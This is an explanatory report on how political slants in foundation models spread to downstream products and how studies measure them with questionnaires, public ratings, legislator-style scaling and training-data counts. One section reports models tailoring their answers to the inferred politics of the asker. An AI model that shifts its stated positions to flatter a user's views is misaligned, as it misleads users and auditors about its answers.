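# How a Foundation Model's Slants Reach Applications, Users and Public Knowledge

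## What a slant is and how it can travel from a model to the public

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a developer trains on broad data and that many people can adapt to their own uses. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which produces text. Foundation models are expensive to build, so most companies that offer an AI product license someone else's model, or copy some of its abilities, and add their own instructions, documents and interface. A search summary, a customer-service chatbot and a writing aid may all run on the same model. A slant is a systematic tendency to favour one side of a dispute or one account of the facts. If the shared model has a slant, it could reach people who do not know which model they are using.

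A foundation model's slant might not reach the products built on it. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested a related idea, that systems built from the same components tend to fail the same individuals. Sharing training data had that effect reliably, but sharing a foundation model gave mixed results. Much depended on how the builder adapted the model. Training a thin new layer on top of a fixed model led to more uniform failures than retraining the model itself. The experiments concerned classification errors, not politics, but they are a reason to check each product instead of assuming it behaves like the model inside it.

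### A product and its parts

Such a product can have many parts. For example, Apple (2026) announced a new version of its assistant Siri in June that runs on models "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models". Gemini is Google's family of foundation models.

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model. Rozado (2025) notes in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that base models tend not to follow instructions, which is why companies seldom release them to users. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer shows it examples of good answers, then rewards the kinds of output that people or other models rate highly. Apple followed this pattern, starting its models from a shared foundation and then combining training on examples with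 several stages of training by reward.

Google seems to have contributed to Apple's models mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's new foundation models don't contain a drop of Gemini*. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* likewise describes models that Apple trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models. Apple stresses that no Google code runs on the phone, but Google's slants could still reach Apple's models, because distillation passes on patterns in answers and needs no shared code.

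A model's knowledge ends with its training data, so many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to the question and the model answers from them. The model and the documents can come from different companies. Miller (2026), in *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*, quotes Federighi, Apple's head of software, as saying that Siri does not use Google Search for its knowledge. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, left web search out of the test it describes in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) because retrieval and source selection are separate systems. A finding of little bias on that test therefore applies to only part of what a ChatGPT user may read.

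Siri is also becoming an agent, a model that takes several steps by itself. Apple says it can search a user's messages and emails and act inside apps. When an agent chooses which web pages to open, that choice can favour one side before the agent writes anything.

### Four forms of slant

A slant is a pattern over many answers, not a single bad one. *A Survey on Predicting the Factuality and the Bias of News Media* (2021) quotes a definition of media bias as a portrayal of reality that is "significantly and systematically (not randomly) distorted". The same condition suits language models because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model could be neutral on average and still give a one-sided answer on a given occasion.

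The simplest form of slant is a pattern of false or outdated factual claims that mostly favor one side. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Outdated claims are probably more common. If a model's training data end just before unemployment falls, the model may keep giving the old, higher figure, which disadvantages whoever is in government.

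A model can also state a position as its own. For example, when a user asks whether the country should adopt a carbon tax, the model might answer yes. OpenAI calls this personal political expression and distinguishes it from reporting that economists or parties hold that view.

Informational bias comes from which facts an answer includes, leaves out or stresses. It is harder to see because every sentence may be true. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave a model three articles about a special election for a North Carolina seat in Congress. They asked how Dan Bishop's association with President Trump had influenced his victory, given the earlier controversies in the district. The NBC News article covered the political scandal surrounding the race, and the Fox News article covered Trump's rally and his attacks on the Democratic candidate. The third explained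 that the vote was essentially a rerun, because the 2018 result had been annulled after allegations of illegal ballot harvesting. The model's answer credited the win to Trump's rally and Bishop's loyalty to Trump's policies. It referred to the annulled result only in passing, as "controversies related to election fraud". A fact-checker would find little to correct in the answer, but it gives readers a different picture of the election from the one in the third article.

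People do not always agree on where such bias begins. When five annotators judged 594 facts that appeared in only one of the articles on an event, their agreement was moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lai and colleagues therefore treat their labels as a reference signal, not as settled truth. The difficulty matters because informational bias is common. In the news articles that *In Plain Sight* (2019) examines, it far outnumbers lexical bias, or bias in word choice, such as "death tax" for "estate tax". Almost half of it appears in quotations, where a journalist can let someone else make the point.

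The remaining form of slant is refusal or omission. The executive order describes a model that refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other groups. A single refusal doesn't reveal the slant, so an auditor has to make the same request from both sides and compare the responses. Some models refuse all sides. Brookings reports in *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* that Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer two political quizzes. That treats the parties alike, though Fisher and colleagues argue that even inaction tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

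### Slanted compared with what?

Suppose an auditor scores each answer for how far it leans, and let *b* be the score of an answer that would count as unslanted. Then

slant = (average score of the answers) − *b*.

A slant is the difference between a model's output and a reference point. Somebody has to choose the reference point, and that choice can change the slant's direction. Fisher and colleagues observe that moderate views are also a political position, so choosing the middle of the political spectrum does not avoid the problem. Stray, Yang and colleagues note in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political test, or the spread of public opinion, is neutral. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

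One candidate for *b* is balance between parties. Anthropic sends its model paired requests, such as one to defend Democratic healthcare policy and one to defend the Republican alternative, and compares the depth and evidence of the replies. Three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Stray and colleagues instead ask people on the two sides of an issue whether they approve of a response, which gives approval levels *s*₁ and *s*₂. They discard any response that could gain approval on one side without losing it on the other, then choose the remaining response with the smallest gap |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. A refusal may have no gap and still fail this test, because both sides dislike it. In their study of 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, a response with one short paragraph for each side won most often, with an average gap in approval below 5 percent. This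 is good evidence that this kind of balance is attainable. But the researchers deliberately chose disputes about values, so the result has no bearing on what a model should do when one side has its facts wrong.

For questions of fact, the natural candidate for a baseline is expert consensus. Wikipedia's neutrality rule, which *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) adapts to audit the two encyclopedias, calls for significant viewpoints to appear fairly and proportionally, without exaggerating fringe views. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) calls it false balance when an answer gives a well-established finding and its fringe rejection equal standing. The three open models in that study did not shift to false balance when users voiced doubts about climate change, vaccines or evolution. Expert consensus is a firm baseline where it exists, but it doesn't settle questions of value, such as how much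 a household ought to pay to slow global warming.

The median voter, who has as many fellow citizens to the left as to the right, is an attractive reference point for a public service because no party gets to define the centre. But the median voter's views differ between countries, change over time and can be factually wrong.

The last candidate for comparison is the source the user would otherwise have read. It need not be neutral, and it varies from person to person. But anyone who wants to know whether AI has changed what people believe needs this comparison, because a left-leaning answer may still move a reader to the right if they would otherwise have read a website that leaned further left.

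For example, a user asks about global warming and gets this reply: "Human activity is the main cause of recent warming. A carbon tax would cut emissions but raise fuel prices." The country, the voter and the newsletter in the table are invented.

| Baseline | Verdict on the answer |
|---|---|
| Balance between two parties, one of which denies that humans are the main cause | Slanted against the party that denies it |
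| Expert consensus | Not slanted |
| A median voter who thinks the causes are half natural | Slanted, mildly, towards the human cause |
| An environmental group's newsletter that never mentions fuel prices | Slanted against the tax |

### Why accuracy and partisan balance can conflict

The first two rows of the table conflict because the parties disagree about a fact. Suppose supporters of one party give an assistant 100 claims, 10 of them false, and supporters of another give it 100 claims, 30 of them false. If the assistant corrects every false claim, it will correct the second group three times as often. To correct both groups equally often, it would have to let 20 of the second group's false claims pass or dispute 20 of the first group's true ones.

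*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter accounts around the 2020 US election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5 percent of those that had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites, and the imbalance held when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites instead of professional fact-checkers. A politically neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced unequal suspensions. The unequal totals don't prove that Twitter was biased, though the study doesn't rule it out. Similarly, an assistant that corrects one party more often isn't necessarily biased.

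A developer who trains a model for truthfulness may shift its politics without meaning to. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this in reward models, which score possible answers during post-training and so steer what an assistant learns to say. Fulay and colleagues trained these models only to prefer true statements to false ones, on material such as everyday facts and school science from which they had removed political content. They then had the models score 13,855 matched pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. This does not show that left-leaning views are correct, because many of the statements express policy preferences that facts alone cannot settle. On taxes and the death penalty, the lean weakened or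 reversed. Fulay and colleagues could not find the cause; quirks of style seemed to explain the pattern in only one of the four datasets.

The executive order requires US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, neutral and nonpartisan. Truthfulness and neutrality can be reconciled under its wording, since it defines neutrality largely as not manipulating answers in favour of an ideology, and an accurate answer can displease a party without doing that. A sensible working rule is to follow expert consensus on factual claims and balance the sides on value judgements. The rule is weakest against informational bias, where the facts are accurate but people disagree about which ones should be included.

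### The chain from training to the public and back

A slant that starts in a model has to pass through several links before it can affect what a population believes. Training comes first, then any models that others derive from the original, then retrieval, the product, the user and the population. Text that people write with AI can then enter the training data of later models. At each link the slant can stay as it was, weaken, grow stronger or reverse. A rough way to picture one link is

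*s*′ = *k* × *s* + *a*,

where *s* is the slant that arrives, *k* is the share that gets through and *a* is whatever slant the link adds of its own. Real links will not be so tidy, and the sum makes sense only if the baseline stays the same throughout; otherwise a change of yardstick will look like a change of slant.

In an invented example, a supplier's model leans 10 points in favour of a carbon tax. Another company distils it and mixes in its own data, which keeps six-tenths of the lean, or 6 points. Adding retrieval makes the model answer mostly from documents, which halves its lean to 3 points, but the documents lean 5 points the other way, so the result is 2 points against the tax. Instructions to present both sides halve that to 1 point against. Someone who relied on an accurate audit of the supplier's model would therefore be wrong about which way the product leans.

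Each of these steps has a real example. Most assistants already lean somewhat left on American measures. For derived models, Rozado reports that fairly cheap further training on politically skewed text can move a model to the left, the centre or the right. In retrieval, Lai and colleagues found that answers adopt the biased facts of some political camps more than those of others, even when the supplied documents include all camps. In products, Anthropic says that its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts, substantially affects Claude's answers. Business customers who build on Claude through its programming interface need not follow Anthropic's standards of even-handedness and can configure it to reflect their own views.

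Users also affect how a slant spreads. A loaded question can draw a slanted answer. In OpenAI's tests, neutral prompts produced little or no bias, while emotionally charged prompts produced a moderate amount. Readers may then accept the answer, ignore it, or distrust it enough to shift their views the other way. Across a population, shifts in opposite directions partly cancel out, but they cancel less when many products have inherited the same slant from one model.

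A model's slant can also reach later models through their training data. Apple, for example, trains its models on publicly available information and synthetic data (material generated by models), among other sources. If someone drafts an essay with an assistant this year and posts it online, another company may train a model on it next year. Whether the slant grows in the process depends on how much of the public text people wrote without help and what they changed in the rest before publishing it.

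## Measuring a model's slant and tracing it to training data

Researchers need to know how large a model's slant is before they can tell how a product changes it. They mainly measure slant by giving the model a political questionnaire, asking people to rate its answers, or placing it on the same scale as politicians and voters. Most results are left of center by American standards, but they differ on how far left, and sometimes on which models lean furthest.

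### Political questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire is the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". Respondents choose one of four answers, from strongly disagree to strongly agree, and the site returns two scores between −10 and +10, one for economic left to right and one for libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) gave this test and two similar ones to 26 models, and found 96.3 percent of models in the libertarian-left quadrant.

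The site keeps its scoring formula secret. To recover it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 random sets of answers and worked backwards from the scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, while 43 affect the social one, so each economic statement carries more weight. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average, and the social coordinate by 0.47. The formula also makes a score near the centre ambiguous. If a researcher rotates the order of the options, as Debevc and colleagues did, a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option averages zero on both axes. A very small model that scores near the centre may therefore be choosing answers without regard to what the statements say.

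How much the wording of the request appears to matter depends on which wordings and models a study compares. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models in 300 configurations each, across 14 languages, and found that the phrasing of the instruction, the language and the answer format all shifted the coordinates considerably. Sakhawat and colleagues found that differences between models explained over 90 percent of the variation in scores, and the wording of the prompt less than 2 percent. These results are compatible, because Sakhawat and colleagues changed only a short introductory phrase and compared seven quite different models, whereas Debevc and colleagues changed many more things and drew their models from just two families. A questionnaire can probably show fairly well which of two models is further left, but it is less reliable for measuring how far left either one is.

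The labels on the axes can mislead too. When Sakhawat and colleagues compared the three tests, the economic scores correlated strongly (above 0.9). But the Political Compass's social score had almost no correlation with another test's measure of attitudes to authority (0.03) and a strong one with that test's measure of cultural progressivism (0.72). A model that scores as "libertarian" on the Political Compass may therefore just be culturally progressive.

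The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all six leaned left. They then asked the models the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats from Republicans, with and without a sentence in which the asker identified as a conservative Republican. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions without that sentence, but on only 14 to 43 percent with it. When the asker instead claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers moved left only about an eighth as far as they had moved right for the conservative.

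Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that an ordinary audit prompt already implies a left-leaning asker. When they asked the models which option the unnamed asker wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic one 75 percent of the time. They also found that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the Republican asker (a correlation of 0.80), and read this as a sign that the models adapt to the asker instead of holding a fixed position. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on six models, and if all six had ended up in about the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved furthest whatever the reason. Still, the shift is clearly large, so an audit score describes the answers an anonymous questioner gets, and a user who has told the model about their politics may get different ones.

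Most questionnaires ask about principles or brief proposals, and models may answer differently when they face a real decision. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested this in Switzerland. He first gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to compare themselves with candidates. All 66 had similar positions, to the left of the average member of parliament. He then had eight flagship models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, vote on 48 real referenda after reading the government's summary of each. These eight agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more on the referenda. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted.

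Barmettler acknowledges that part of that change comes from replacing a four-point scale with a yes or no, but the new scale wouldn't explain why the order of the parties changed. The models may also have been reproducing known results, since the votes took place between 2021 and 2026 and many of the outcomes were probably in the training data. GPT-5.4 matched the actual outcome in 97.9 percent of cases. If it was partly reproducing results, its votes would look like those of the Swiss majority whatever its own lean. In the same referenda, Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed a slant that doesn't fit on a left-right scale, voting no 94 percent of the time on progressive and conservative proposals alike.

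### Asking the public

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked Americans to rate the slant of the answers. The 10,007 respondents compared answers in pairs and made about 180,000 assessments. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, and one widely used model as leaning left on 24 of the 30 topics. Republicans saw a stronger left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies.

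One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should not, because executions leave no second chance. The answer did not mention victims' families or the possibility that the death penalty deters crime, and respondents saw it as left-leaning. It contained two forms of slant, a stated position and informational bias, which a rating of the whole answer does not measure separately.

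Respondents saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, and on average they could not distinguish Google's or DeepSeek's from neutral. Hall (2025), *AI's Political Architecture*, reports a later round covering the major models available by late summer 2025. Respondents rated all of them except Google's Gemini as left-leaning, and Grok as the furthest left, although Musk has promised to make Grok politically neutral.

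This method comes closer than a questionnaire to what users read, because the models write their answers freely. But people can mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall limited this problem by choosing topics that mainly concern values, so their results provide little evidence about slant in factual answers. They also measured neutrality only as Americans saw it in 2025.

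Having a model do the rating would be much cheaper for a company than running a survey of this size, but Hall and his colleagues found that models' ratings often differ from people's. That is a problem for the self-assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, which use the companies' own models as graders.

### Placing models beside legislators and voters

Political scientists usually place legislators on an ideological scale by who votes with whom. Two senators who nearly always vote together are placed close together, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which bills are left-wing. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 43 models in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They told each model to vote on 1,221 bills as a member of the House of Representatives, then to decide 1,749 cases as a Supreme Court justice. The models also answered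 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 voters.

A standard version of the method, which Aldahoul and colleagues applied to the survey, gives the probability that a respondent takes the conservative side of a question as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the respondent's position from left to right, *b* is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to take either side, and *a* is how sharply the question divides people. A computer finds the values that best fit everyone's answers at once. For their main comparison with voters, Aldahoul and colleagues used a simpler technique that finds the single weighted sum of answers that best captures the differences between respondents.

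The results depended on the role. On the bills, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. On the court cases, every model fell to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, yet most agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. On the survey, every model fell on the Democratic side, and several were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter.

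Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that the models appear moderate on average because their strongly partisan positions cancel out. The survey shows some of this offsetting. Mistral Large, for instance, is liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. But there were few strongly conservative positions to offset the liberal ones. Across all models and issues, about half the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. The conclusion fits the court cases better, where models sided with each party's justices about equally often. But Aldahoul and colleagues note that the political direction of a bill or case is rarely obvious from its text, so some of those votes may reflect confusion more than ideology.

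Their measure of inconsistency also needs careful interpretation. They scored each conservative survey answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1, then took the variance. With only these two scores, the variance is 1 − *m*², where *m* is the average, so it measures how one-sided the answers are, not how strong the positions are. The typical model's variance of 0.60 corresponds to taking the same side on about 82 percent of questions, and the median voter's 0.79 to about 73 percent. By this measure, the models are about as one-sided as strong partisans, whose average variance is 0.61.

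### How far the methods agree

The ratings and the survey scaling both found that most models lean left of the American public on contested policy questions, and that the lean varies by topic. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the methods have little in common. Human readers rated the models' free-form prose, while the survey scaling placed one-word answers on a statistical scale. Neither result supports treating a model's slant as a single number that holds for every task.

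The studies agree much less about individual models. Hall's respondents put Grok furthest left, while Aldahoul and colleagues found that Grok models were the most conservative on average. The studies tested different versions, which may account for some of the gap, and the choice of topics may also contribute. In another comparison, Aldahoul and colleagues took the questions from about 1,000 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five other models. Three AI judges then labelled each answer. They labelled 20.4 percent of Grok 4.1 Fast's answers liberal and 13.4 percent conservative, the highest conservative share of any model. It leaned liberal on criminal justice and conservative on war and surveillance, so its apparent position depends heavily on which topics a researcher picks.

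The same comparison gives a rough estimate of how often a slant appears in ordinary use. The judges labelled between 64 and 81 percent of each model's answers neutral. Every model leaned liberal overall, by between 6 percentage points for the original ChatGPT answers and 24 for Mistral Large 3. The exact percentages are uncertain because the judges agreed with one another only modestly (0.38, where 1 is perfect), but the results suggest that most answers to political questions are less partisan than the questionnaires imply.

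### The developer's country

A model's slant seems to depend on where its developer is based for some subjects but not others. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in six languages. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked how favourable the writer seemed to be towards the person. American models prompted in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The Chinese models were more positive about Chinese, Soviet and North Korean leaders. This comparison changes the developer and the language together, but separate averages for each show that both matter. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *AI models tend to reflect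 the political ideologies of their creators* that the effects may be fairly small in isolation.

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models 24 questions, most of them about international disputes. DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China. Of the other eight models, two took that side on Tibet, one on artificial islands, and none on minority rights, Xinjiang or the South China Sea. One model cannot represent a country's whole industry, but *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports similar problems in several Chinese models asked about Taiwan's sovereignty. Ko, who sits in Taiwan's parliament, also found that 15 of 17 models took measurably different stances in Chinese and in English.

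A developer's country seems to matter much less on domestic policy. Barmettler found no relationship between a developer's country and its models' positions on Smartvote across 66 models, including Chinese, American, French, Canadian and Israeli ones. A plausible explanation is that governments care a lot about what models say about their territory and critics, but little about what they say on issues like the Swiss minimum wage.

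### Counting the politics in training data

If models from different companies and countries lean the same way on domestic policy, their training data are an obvious possible cause. Most companies keep those data secret. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) therefore studied three models with public training data: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They chose models whose training sets barely overlap, so that a shared source would not explain any similarity.

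They began by drawing random samples, since the largest corpus holds about 4 terabytes of text. They used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in a single pass through the corpus. They aimed for 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from most of the others, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. They then removed non-English text.

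Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label took precedence when they disagreed. "Neutral" covered both text without politics and political text without a clear lean. Ceron and colleagues had tested this method on news articles that people had already labelled. It correctly labelled 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. Most of the left-leaning articles it missed were labelled neutral.

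| Corpus | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Post-training OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
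| Preference pairs | Post-training OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all six corpora, by the widest margins in the post-training data. Political material makes up a small part of each corpus, and its share of the post-training sets is less than half its share of the pretraining sets. The high ratio for the example answers comes from 3,289 left-leaning and 523 right-leaning documents in a sample of about 145,000. Equal counts would not necessarily be neutral, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue for them.

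The next step was to compare the data with the models on eight policy issues, including the welfare state, migration, environmental protection, and law and order. For each issue, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether a document supported or opposed the policy. The corpus then received the score

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing).

A corpus with 300 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 100 against would score +0.5.

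To score the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries. One proposes free childcare for all parents on at least three days a week, and agreeing with it counts as support for the welfare state. Because wording affects answers, they wrote each statement in six ways, including a negated and a reversed version, and combined each with 12 different instructions. They ran every combination 30 times, which makes 6 × 12 × 30 = 2,160 answers per statement. A model's stance on a policy is the average

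(1/*n*) × Σ *a*ⱼ*r*ⱼ,

where *n* is the number of relevant statements, *r*ⱼ runs from −1 (always disagrees with statement *j*) to +1 (always agrees), and *a*ⱼ is +1 if agreeing supports the policy and −1 if it opposes it. This addresses much of the instability that troubles single questionnaires.

The models and their training data mostly had similar stances. Both tended to favour social welfare, environmental protection, an open foreign policy and a liberal society, and to oppose free-market economics and restrictions on migration. On law and order, most models and corpora had only a weak stance. Across the eight issues, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88.

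### Does the data cause the slant?

Each correlation rests on only eight points, so a correlation of 0.88 does not prove that models absorb their politics from their data. For Falcon 2, which also scored 0.88, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. Pythia's correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, apparently because the model gave so many invalid answers. Five of the seven comparisons behind the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so the seven are not independent tests.

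The choice of issues also makes a high correlation easy to get, because some of the eight policies are left-wing and others right-wing. If a corpus scored +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one, and a model scored +0.2 and −0.2, their correlation would be 1, even though the model's stances would be much weaker and the two would share only a general lean to the left. Much of the 0.88 could come from this kind of broad agreement.

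The correlation also doesn't show that a model's stances come from its own training data. The stances of the four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with a second, then the model must correlate with the second at 0.71 or higher, even if it was never trained on that corpus. All four corpora consist largely of public English text, and the models may reflect such text in general more than any company's selection from it.

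The language models that labelled the documents could introduce a slant of their own. If they tend to label left-leaning documents as neutral, as their errors on the news articles suggest they might, the true ratios would be higher. They also labelled 14 percent of neutral news articles as left or right. Most web pages are easier to recognise as non-political, but because only about one document in twenty counts as political, even a low error rate among the rest could distort the ratio. Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known lean, which requires no classifier, and found the same leftward imbalance in the three pretraining corpora they checked, so the direction of the imbalance is more certain than its size.

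Results from base models suggest that the slant does not come only from post-training. Ceron and colleagues found that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant on the eight issues, though often more weakly. Falcon 2's base model was similar. Pythia, however, had no statistically significant stance on half the issues and leaned slightly towards restricting migration.

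Aldahoul and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of three other models and reached a different conclusion, that the slant comes mainly from post-training. On the voter survey, most of the base models sat near the political centre, and all three moved left after post-training, to near the average strong Democrat. But base models often answer questionnaires erratically, and erratic answers tend to average out near the middle, which can hide a weak lean. Aldahoul and colleagues had to exclude a fourth base model because it always chose the first option. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the three they kept, was already between a weak and a strong Democrat on the 2022 survey.

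Most likely, pretraining gives many models a weak lean to the left, and post-training makes that lean stronger and more consistent. Post-training might do this by adding slanted examples or by making the model better at expressing a lean it already had. But it does not move every score in the same direction. Sakhawat and colleagues found that post-training moved Llama 3 70B left on the Political Compass's economic axis, from −0.49 to −4.24, but made it less libertarian on the social axis, from −4.31 to −2.72.

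The political content of the data may not fully explain a model's slant either. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave four models further training on eight datasets, half of them political and half not. The non-political data shifted the models' scores about as often as the political data did. Similarly, the reward models in the previous section leaned left after training on apparently non-political facts. To settle the question, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different political mixes and check whether the models' stances shift to match. Ceron and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

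## What fine-tuned and distilled models inherit

Few companies use a foundation model exactly as its developer released it. Many fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers. Others distil it into a model of their own. Most foundation models lean somewhat left on American measures, so a builder needs to know whether that lean remains after fine-tuning or distillation, and whether the new training data can add another.

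The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pretrained model carry over into the tasks that people fine-tune it for. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. Most tests of the hypothesis concern gender, race or religion, so they are only indirect evidence about political slant.

### Early evidence for the hypothesis

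*When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) showed that an image-recognition model can pass on a bias to models adapted from it. The researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in a large training set, so that the model learned to connect the square with dogs. They then adapted the model to new tasks whose training pictures contained no squares. When they pasted squares onto test pictures, the adapted model made more mistakes than one without the planted bias.

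A very simple classifier shows why this can happen. Suppose it gives each feature of a picture a weight. After each training example, with features *x* and correct label *y* (0 or 1), the weights *w* change as follows:

*w* ← *w* − *η*(*σ*(*w*·*x*) − *y*)*x*.

Here *σ*(*w*·*x*) is the predicted probability that the label is 1, and *η* sets the size of the step. Every change to *w* is a multiple of *x*. If the new pictures never contain a yellow square, the entry of *x* for the square is always zero, so its weight doesn't change.

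Fine-tuning a deep network can change its features, so it can weaken a bias even when the new data contain nothing related to it. Salman and colleagues found that the planted bias was weaker when they retrained every layer than when they retrained only the last one. Adding squares at random to the new training pictures removed the bias, but only if they retrained every layer. Biases that had not been planted also persisted, and a model that associated yellow circles with tennis balls remained sensitive to yellow circles after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis balls.

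In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two older language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and Reddit. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left on the Political Compass, and right-leaning text moved them right. RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts, but most shifts were much smaller.

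They then fine-tuned four partisan versions of RoBERTa on the same task data to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy differed by less than three points, but the errors fell on different groups. The left-leaning Reddit version scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the right-leaning Reddit version scored 88.0 and 86.9. The versions were also stricter with misinformation from outlets of the opposite political leaning.

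These differences are small and not fully consistent. Feng and colleagues describe right-leaning models as better at detecting hate speech against men, but of the two Reddit versions, the left-leaning one did better by 2.5 points. Debevc and colleagues tested newer models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, on 13,320 texts from the same hate speech source, balanced across ten target groups. They instructed the models to adopt political personas instead of retraining them. The persona mattered less than the model's size or the group under attack, and a persona's place on the Political Compass did not correspond simply to a bias for or against particular groups. A political slant can probably reach a moderation tool, but most of it does not seem to carry over.

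### Early evidence against it

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks: predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and flagging toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each occupation they calculated

ratio = (share of "she" biographies classified correctly) / (share of "he" biographies classified correctly).

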